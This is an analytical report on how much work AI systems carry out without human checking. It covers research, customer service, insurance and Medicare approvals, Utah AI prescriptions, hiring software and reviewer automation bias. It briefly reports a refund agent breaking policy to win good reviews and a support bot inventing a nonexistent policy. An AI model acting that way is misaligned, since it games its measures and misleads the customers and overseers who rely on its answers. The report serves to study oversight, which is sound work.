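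Researchers used Claude least for forming hypotheses and collecting data, the two tasks that come before analysis. A model can't pipette a sample or interview a patient, which explains the low figure for collecting data. Forming hypotheses needs no laboratory, so the low figure there suggests that scientists prefer to do it themselves or find Claude's suggestions poor. It could also mean that they ask for ideas during sessions that are mainly about something else. Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists found a similar pattern, though the respondents were all active AI users and mostly worked in the life and health sciences.

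Using AI for help with writing often doesn't involve delegating research. A biologist who has Claude tidy up the English in her paper has still done the research herself. If she gives Claude the raw data and accepts its conclusions, she has delegated an important part of the study, even if she writes every sentence herself. Software that looks for AI-written text would flag the first paper and miss the second, so the number of papers with AI-sounding prose is a poor measure of how much research AI systems carry out.

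The data analysis sessions are closer to delegation, but they vary in how much the scientist delegates. One scientist may ask which statistical test to use and then run it herself, while another may upload a spreadsheet and ask what it shows. In Claude Code the agent can run the analysis itself, so the 48.1% probably includes more sessions of the second kind.

A few projects let agents run the whole process. *Comprehension Audits* cites an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents repeatedly run training experiments on a small language model without anyone reviewing the intermediate results. It also cites an article in *Nature* by Lu and colleagues on automating AI research from end to end. Karpathy's experiments need only one graphics processor, so a mistake does little harm beyond wasting some computing time. Running experiments this way would be much riskier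 for a model that millions of people would use.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do some of the checking. An author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is equally strict whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and no expert has to follow the argument.

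In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

A formal proof greatly reduces how much a human has to read. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose the theorem concerns all even numbers above 2, but the formal version mistakenly also requires them to be below 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that shows nothing about even numbers. An expert could catch this by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, without working through the proof.

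Someone has to read the whole argument of a manuscript without a formal proof to check it. If that took an expert 40 hours per manuscript, a collection of 722 would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Many of the manuscripts would also need specialists in a narrow field, who have their own research to do.

Most other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Software can confirm that an agent calculated an average correctly, but not that the laboratory labelled the samples correctly or that the experiment measured what the researchers meant to study.

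## How much customer service runs without staff?

Salesforce's chief executive reported in 2025 that AI handled about half of the company's support conversations. By May 2026, Commonwealth Bank of Australia's chatbot was reportedly resolving almost nine in ten of its conversations without an employee. Such figures measure how often staff took no part, but not how often customers got the right answer. Each covers one company, and often only its chats, so they don't give a share for the whole industry.

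When AI answers alone, the customer gets the reply as soon as the system writes it, without a review step like the pull request in software development. It therefore matters who discovers a wrong answer and how soon.

### Helping staff or handling the case alone

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, first released in 2023), the best-known early study of AI in customer service, covered about 5,000 support workers whose software suggested replies during chats. With the tool, they resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and novices gained the most. Workers could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, so the study doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone.

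Many companies still use AI this way. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that advisers at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code. Now they type a prompt. The software does more than suggest a reply, but an adviser still asks for each action. If the 64% cut in handling time is accurate, one adviser could handle up to 2.8 times as many cases. A company could cut many support jobs and still have a person involved in every case, so falling headcount is weak evidence that AI works alone.

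Companies can now buy ready-made agents that handle a whole case. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS added such agents to its customer-service software in December 2026. The launch doesn't show how many shops let these agents issue refunds without an employee's approval.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the most widely quoted claim. In February 2024 it said its new assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in one month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats (announcement reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). OpenAI, which supplied the model, says the assistant could also manage refunds and returns.

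Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time human agents. Each would have had to handle about 3,300 chats a month, or one every three minutes of the working day. Yet Klarna also said that customers' errands took 11 minutes before the assistant was introduced and under 2 minutes with it. Both figures can be right if employees handled several chats at once, or if the assistant got the shortest ones. In the second case, some of the time was saved because the questions were easier.

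Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries. This is better evidence of quality, because customers who get a wrong answer often come back, although some give up instead.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. The new workers were freelancers, and a spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these hires, still did not replace employees who left, though news reports often described the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 the company raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time agents. By late 2026 that estimate was a year old and the two-thirds share was nearly three, so neither reliably shows how Klarna works now.

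### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, including an agent platform called Agentforce that it uses for its own support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that he also said AI and staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations.

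Despite the even split, AI may have finished fewer than half the cases, because the company could count a conversation in both totals if an AI agent starts it and an employee completes it. Benioff was also promoting a product his company sells.

In 2026 Salesforce published accounts of support engineers who had moved to other roles, such as contract renewals, so the loss of 4,000 support jobs doesn't mean that 4,000 people were dismissed. Benioff's figure of 5,000 support staff is from 2025, and the department may have grown or shrunk since.

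### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, reversed one set of job cuts and then automated much more of its service. In July 2025, according to ITPro, it declared 45 customer-service roles redundant, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disagreed. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, with managers offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones.

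The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". A bot can save 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls still rises, if customers have other reasons to phone. The bank needed the total to decide how many people to employ, and the staff answering the phones knew it was rising.

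Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, but gives no source for the figure. The bank had also cut hundreds of chat workers, many of them contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg, according to unnamed people in a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026). A spokesperson for the bank said it had added more than 140 roles at Australian call centres over six months. The 45 jobs it restored were also in Australia, and the reported cuts abroad were several times that number.

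The same report describes proportionally smaller cuts at Microsoft, whose customer-service workforce fell from about 50,000 to 40,000 over several years, and at Uber, which cut 10% of its customer-service jobs. Companies first automate "tier one" support, which covers routine questions such as an account balance or a changed flight. A company can therefore automate a high share of its chats and still employ a large staff to handle the hard cases.

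### What a resolution rate measures

"Resolved" sounds like a verdict on the answer, but it often describes only how the chat ended. A simple version of the measure is

resolution rate = chats the AI closed without passing them to staff ÷ all chats the AI handled.

Some companies ask customers to confirm that the answer helped, but many customers close the window without replying, and the company has to decide how to count them. Intercom charges for each chat that its support agent, Fin, resolves. It has counted a chat as an "assumed resolution" if the customer left after the last answer without asking for more help, so it earns its fee whether the customer got what they needed or gave up in annoyance.

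A company can raise its resolution rate by making help harder to get. Suppose the AI closes 700 of 1,000 chats and passes the other 300 to staff, for a rate of 70%. The company then hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 300 customers leave instead. Their chats count as resolved, so the rate rises to 80%, although the company has helped fewer people. In *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, Small (2026) blames this sort of incentive for the loops in which customers get stuck.

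From 1 January 2027, a California law will require businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule should help people who know that the chatbot has failed them, but it won't help someone who believes a wrong answer and never asks for a person.

To find those wrong answers, someone has to check a sample of chats against the company's policies and records. Suppose auditors check a random sample of the 700 resolved chats and find that 8% had the wrong outcome. That implies that 56 of the 700 were wrongly counted as successes, so 644 of the 1,000 chats ended correctly without staff, or 64.4% instead of 70%.

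A sample audit estimates the number of errors but doesn't find them all. If the auditors read 200 of the 700 chats, an 8% error rate means they found 16 wrong outcomes. The company can correct those 16, but it doesn't know who the other 40 or so affected customers are. Because of chance in the sampling, the true number of wrong outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80.

Audits suit customer service because the sample doesn't need to grow with the number of chats. Reading 200 chats gives nearly the same precision for a million as for 10,000. But the same error rate harms more customers as volume grows. Microsoft says its platform manages more than two million conversations a month for Commonwealth Bank, by voice and by message. If AI resolved a million of them alone and got 1% wrong, 10,000 customers a month would get a wrong outcome.

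### Who notices the errors

In one well-known failure, a customer discovered a chatbot's error before the company did. Jake Moffatt, travelling after his grandmother's death, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, which Moffatt learned when the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat and might have struggled to prove his case without it.

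The other failure happened in April 2025 at the company behind Cursor, the code editor. Some users found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When they wrote to support, an AI bot replied that this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. Before the company corrected the answer, users had discussed it online and some had announced that they were cancelling. Fortune's report on the case quotes an engineering manager who warned against depending entirely on a bot for support.

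Customers do not always notice an agent's mistake immediately, or report it. Moffatt had already bought his tickets when he discovered the mistake, and a customer who gains from an error has no reason to report it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that when an agent deals directly with customers, failure is "immediate and visible". That is roughly true of the Cursor case, where thousands of people could see that something was wrong.

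In an example attributed to IBM, a customer-service agent began approving refunds that broke company policy after such approvals drew good reviews. It was in effect pursuing good reviews instead of following the policy. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relays the story from a 2026 CNBC report. Its account doesn't give the name of the company that used the agent, the date, the sums involved or how long the refunds went on.

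It is also unclear how the agent learned from the reviews. The language model inside an agent doesn't normally learn from each conversation, so somebody must have fed the reviews back to it, for instance through further training or a stored memory of past cases. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether many refund agents share this weakness or one company designed its agent badly. The case is best treated as a plausible anecdote.

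It is still a useful warning that companies can miss an agent's errors if they check only its ratings and resolution rate. Customers who got an undeserved refund would be satisfied and would not write again, so both measures would have looked good. Somebody would have had to compare the payments with the refund policy to catch the error.

### What managers and customers report

In a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders commissioned by the messaging company Sinch, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent because of governance failures. The leading reasons were exposed customer data (31%) and false statements or damage to the brand (22%), according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

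A company that rolled back one of its ten agents would count toward the 74%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that failed. It also doesn't mean these companies gave up on AI, since 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in it. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and it used the results to argue that companies need more safety features in their communications infrastructure.

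Rollbacks were more common, at 81%, among companies that considered their safeguards fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures sooner. That may be right, but these companies may also run more agents. If each agent independently had a one-in-four chance of being rolled back, a company with two agents would have a 44% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with six would have an 82% chance, regardless of monitoring.

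Customers have mixed views of AI service. In a Qualtrics survey that Small describes, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, about four times the rate for AI use in general. Customer Experience Dive reports that a round-the-clock service agent was the second most popular idea for an AI agent in a survey of 18,000 consumers by IBM and the National Retail Federation. People can want such an agent and still dislike the ones they have used. Qualtrics and IBM both sell products for customer service, so neither survey is independent.

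None of these surveys can measure how often AI gives wrong answers. A customer who believes a false answer may report that the chatbot helped, and a manager can report only the failures that somebody noticed.

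## Which decisions about people and money does AI make?

In most documented cases, AI scores, ranks or recommends, and a person or company remains formally responsible for the decision. Records rarely show how long anyone spends looking at a case. Utah has the clearest published plan for reducing the human role. It lets AI systems renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, has let them write new ones for acne. If the early stages go well, physicians will check only a sample of these prescriptions.

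Many of the systems in this debate are not AI agents, and some aren't AI at all. A fixed rule might reject any claim whose diagnosis code is missing from a list. A scoring model uses patterns in past cases to produce a number, such as a predicted length of stay. A language model can read free text, and an agent built on one can also act on what it reads. A simple system can still do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended before 2023, unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on the assumption that they earned their annual income evenly over the year.

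### Coverage decisions at private insurers

UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a scoring model rather than a language model, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lawsuit that two families brought in November 2023. The insurer stopped paying for the care of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, after about 19 days. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

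Formally, a person decides, but internal documents show that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the model, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, which would allow exceptions, but it still gave staff an incentive to agree with the model.

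The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is an allegation based only on denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, patients appealed about 0.2% of denials and won about 90% of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90%, but these figures don't show how far below.

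In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. The plans therefore reversed at least about a tenth of all denials, although some reversals may have followed new paperwork rather than a mistake. Even though appeals often succeed, they correct few errors if most people accept the first decision.

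In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to "supplant physician decision-making", according to the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The order doesn't settle whether UnitedHealth designed it for that purpose.

The Cigna case is older and involves simpler software. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system handled common, low-cost procedures that patients had already received, so it denied nobody care. Patients could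 still be left with the bill, however. Patients suing Cigna over the denials asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, had rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR, which requires approval in six states for certain treatments Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors can skip the request, but then face a review before Medicare pays. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists the six companies, one per state, that use AI and machine learning to check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Their tools are proprietary, so it is unclear how much of the checking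 language models do.

The AI is not allowed to make the final decision to refuse payment, because a licensed clinician has to recommend it. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* presents this claim alongside an official estimate that only 62% of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt. Both can be true if people handled the other 38%. Even then, the software determines which requests clinicians see, and there is no public figure for how long they spend on each.

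HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty helps only if doctors appeal, but appeals can take weeks, and doctors in Washington state say the work takes up much of their staff's time, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. An Ohio urology executive estimated that even first requests took two weeks instead of the planned 72 hours. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, an Oklahoma rancher describes ten hours of driving for an injection that used to need one trip.

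TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The records show that within three months of the launch, Medicare had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct failures.

The trial has reduced treatment. A research letter by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. That was roughly 6,000 fewer treatments over six months in the records they studied. The researchers can't yet tell whether patients needed that care. The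 comparison also can't isolate the AI's effect, because the other states had no approval requirement. Human reviewers applying the same rules might have cut treatment just as much, or doctors may have stopped requesting approval.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Doctronic, a health company, runs a generative AI chat system that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. State and federal law don't ordinarily let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system checks the patient's identity and medicine bottle, asks about side effects and other drugs, and decides whether to renew the prescription or pass the case to a physician. It can't handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

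Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) specifies how human review decreases over time. The table compares it with a newer trial by Nolla Health, described below.

| Trial | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Physician reviews a monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals |
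| Nolla, acne treatments | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Utah has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 renewals spread evenly would have covered each drug only once or twice. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must still approve the move to the second stage. This is a clear improvement, but even 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with a dangerous error rate of up to 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

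TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months, when physicians still reviewed every recommendation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who thought nearly a third of those referrals were overcautious.

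A renewal can be safe even if a physician would have wanted a blood test first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reports no serious incidents and rates the disagreements as carrying moderate risk at most. But if the 9% persisted into the last stage, a physician would have wanted more information on 90 of every 1,000 AI renewals, and a 5–10% sample would include only about five to nine of those. The physician would also see them after the patient had the medicine, and someone with a 30-day supply might have finished it before the monthly review.

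Agreement between the AI and physicians is also one of the measures used to decide whether a trial advances. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement and help end full review sooner. The 9% figure suggests that physicians at Doctronic weren't routinely doing this. To confirm it, the state would need to know how long physicians spent on each case, or have some cases reviewed twice.

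In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the safety concern in the first stage, but not in the later stages, when the board's objection is strongest.

Nolla's trial, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because no doctor has already prescribed the drug. The patient scans their face, and the AI rates the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Acne is a sensible place to start because the drugs are low-risk. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives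 With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other trials approved at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic-floor exercises. Both also start with human review and relax it later.

Patients in the renewal trials can ask for a physician at any point, pharmacists can refer a case back, and anyone can complain to the state. As with customer-service chatbots, these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem.

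### Job applications

*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on AI in hiring, concerns comparison and ranking software, not AI agents. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the court papers, lists the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

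Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He became suspicious when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The timing suggests that nobody read the application just before the email went out, but it doesn't show that AI rejected him. The system could have applied an employer's fixed rule, such as a required licence, or sent out a decision that a recruiter had made on Friday.

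Workday says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools make no hiring decisions and customers keep full control. That can be true while the software still determines who gets considered. If 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 50 applications the software ranks highest, a person still chooses everyone who gets an interview, but nobody looks at the other 450. The recruiter may not click "reject" on any of those until the job is filled.

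An applicant usually can't appeal and may not know that software ranked them. This also matters in court, because each of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination part of the case must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On 10 November 2026, Workday argued that there is no evidence that its AI did this and asked the judge to break up the group. It also opposed the wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants.

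The judge in the Workday lawsuit has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it (The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* explains the difference). On 22 June 2026, she allowed most of the amended case to continue, including a claim about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can result from illness. Her rulings decide only whether the claims may proceed, not whether Workday discriminated.

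Nobody knows how many applications AI screens out. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) repeats a figure from court filings that more than 80% of US employers use AI-powered recruiting or screening in some capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's finding that only about a fifth of US firms use AI at all. The 80% figure probably refers to large employers, or includes employers whose "AI" is a simple keyword filter.

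### Government rules and contracts

WISeR is one documented case of a government using AI to sort claims. Two other cases definitely involve language models, and in both, a person was supposed to check the model's output while under pressure to work quickly.

In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica examined the code and reported in June 2025 that the model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The program marked over 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them.

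The department said that its employees made the final decisions after review, and the engineer agreed that nobody should follow his program's output unchecked. Staff may have had good reasons to cancel those two dozen contracts. But a list of 2,000 candidates for cancellation affects the review even when it is wrong, because staff have to defend the contracts on it and can ignore the rest. When the government ends a contract early, the supplier can claim certain costs but can rarely force the government to continue it, and a veteran who relied on the service cannot appeal directly.

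The Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations, ProPublica reported in January 2026. A presenter told staff the model could do 80–90% of the writing, and the top lawyer said the department wanted rules that were "good enough". The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

This is drafting, the second step on the ladder of delegation, and US law subjects it to more checks than most office work gets. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down. Those checks depend on outsiders having time to read what agencies propose. If drafting becomes much faster and agencies propose many more rules, companies with lawyers will probably keep up better than members of the public.

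### Purchasing, payments and production

There is very little public evidence on to what extent AI agents make operational decisions inside companies. Firms have no duty to report it, mistakes usually harm only the firm or its suppliers, and most available accounts come from vendors. Surveys of agent use record whether a company has agents in a department, but not what those agents are allowed to buy or pay for.

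Banks have used scoring models to decide on card payments for years. When someone uses a card, a model estimates the risk of fraud in a fraction of a second, and the bank approves or declines the payment without human review. A cardholder finds out about a wrong refusal immediately and can phone the bank. Banks process an enormous number of payments this way, but this shows little about language-model agents, because the scoring model has one narrow task and banks later learn which payments were fraudulent.

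The best-documented case of an AI agent handling purchasing is a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let Claude manage the shop for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Newer models would probably do better, and results from an office shop may not apply to a supply chain. The experiment is useful mainly because Anthropic published the failures, which companies rarely do for their own purchasing systems.

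There is even less evidence on production, and there are no reliable figures for how often language models decide what to make or when to stop a line. Factories have long used automatic controllers, which follow fixed rules or equations to keep a temperature or pressure within limits. Google reported in 2018 that a machine-learning system was directly controlling the cooling in some of its data centres, though operators could take over. Neither is an example of a language model making production decisions.

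### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed general rule on human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny). Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

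The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each case or catch a set share of errors. Its most concrete requirement is that when AI identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

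Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU rule, may do more in the meantime. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. But in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court considered how much the score influenced the outcome as well as who took the last step.

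In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. When a manager is involved, the ban's effect depends on how much the manager has to do for the decision not to count as the AI's alone. If reading the AI's recommendation and clicking "confirm" were enough, employers could comply without changing much.

### How review becomes nominal

A rule about who must make a decision, such as a licensed clinician, is easy to enforce because an inspector can check for a signature. A rule about how carefully that person thinks is much harder to enforce, so companies can fully comply with a review requirement while their reviews get steadily less careful.

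Suppose an insurer's software recommends 720 denials a day, and two doctors each spend six hours a day reviewing them. Each denial gets one minute. If the number of recommendations doubles and the insurer hires nobody, each denial gets 30 seconds. A doctor still signs every denial, so the share reviewed stays at 100%, and the insurer's records of who decided look the same.

A review can be ineffective even when the reviewer has enough time. naviHealth allegedly set employees a target that penalized them for disagreeing with the prediction, so even an employee with a whole afternoon for one patient would have had a reason to accept it. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can't notice what it left out. The California ban and Article 14 could both fail in these ways if regulators accept the presence of a reviewer as proof of review.

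Regulators could ask for better evidence, including the time spent on each case, what the reviewer opened, how often reviewers overruled the system, and how often appeals reversed the decision. None of these is enough alone. A low overrule rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate for coding agents' commands, and a company could require reviewers to keep a file open for five minutes without ensuring that they read it. Time records would still have been useful, because 1.2 seconds per denial would have been hard to justify to an inspector.

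A person who reviews in name only can also be blamed when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which responsibility for a failure falls on a person who had little control over the system. A physician's name on a prescription gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, even if nobody checked whether the drug was safe for that patient. Utah tries to keep the risk from falling on the physician alone by requiring the companies to carry insurance or set aside their own funds, and by keeping patients' right to sue.

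## How well can people check AI's work?

People catch many of AI's mistakes, but they often accept a wrong answer that looks well supported. In a 2025 randomised trial, doctors given AI advice with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than doctors given sound advice, although all had trained in evaluating AI output. Careful checking takes attention, knowledge and time, and working with AI seems to strain all three. Still, checking work is often much quicker than doing it, so delegation can save time even when the AI makes many mistakes.

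### Attention

People had trouble monitoring mostly reliable machines long before language models. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves the operator to monitor the machine and to take over or call for help when it fails. In a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), she explained that people monitor badly because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to checking code or medical advice, where there is always something new to read, but people checking these are also looking for a rare fault among many correct answers.

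Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, may have the same cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. On this account, even a diligent reviewer can miss an error when busy with something else.

The best recent test with professionals is a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors, each with 20 hours of training on language models, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's ordinary advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

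Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss averaged about 28 points on the three flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points.

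The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that loss may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial was also small. Its results cover 44 participants, though its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and its citations. Their accuracy then rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

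In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read its citations more generously. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that apparent evidence can make checkers less likely to reject a wrong answer. The tidy descriptions and passing tests that often come with AI-written pull requests could have a similar effect.

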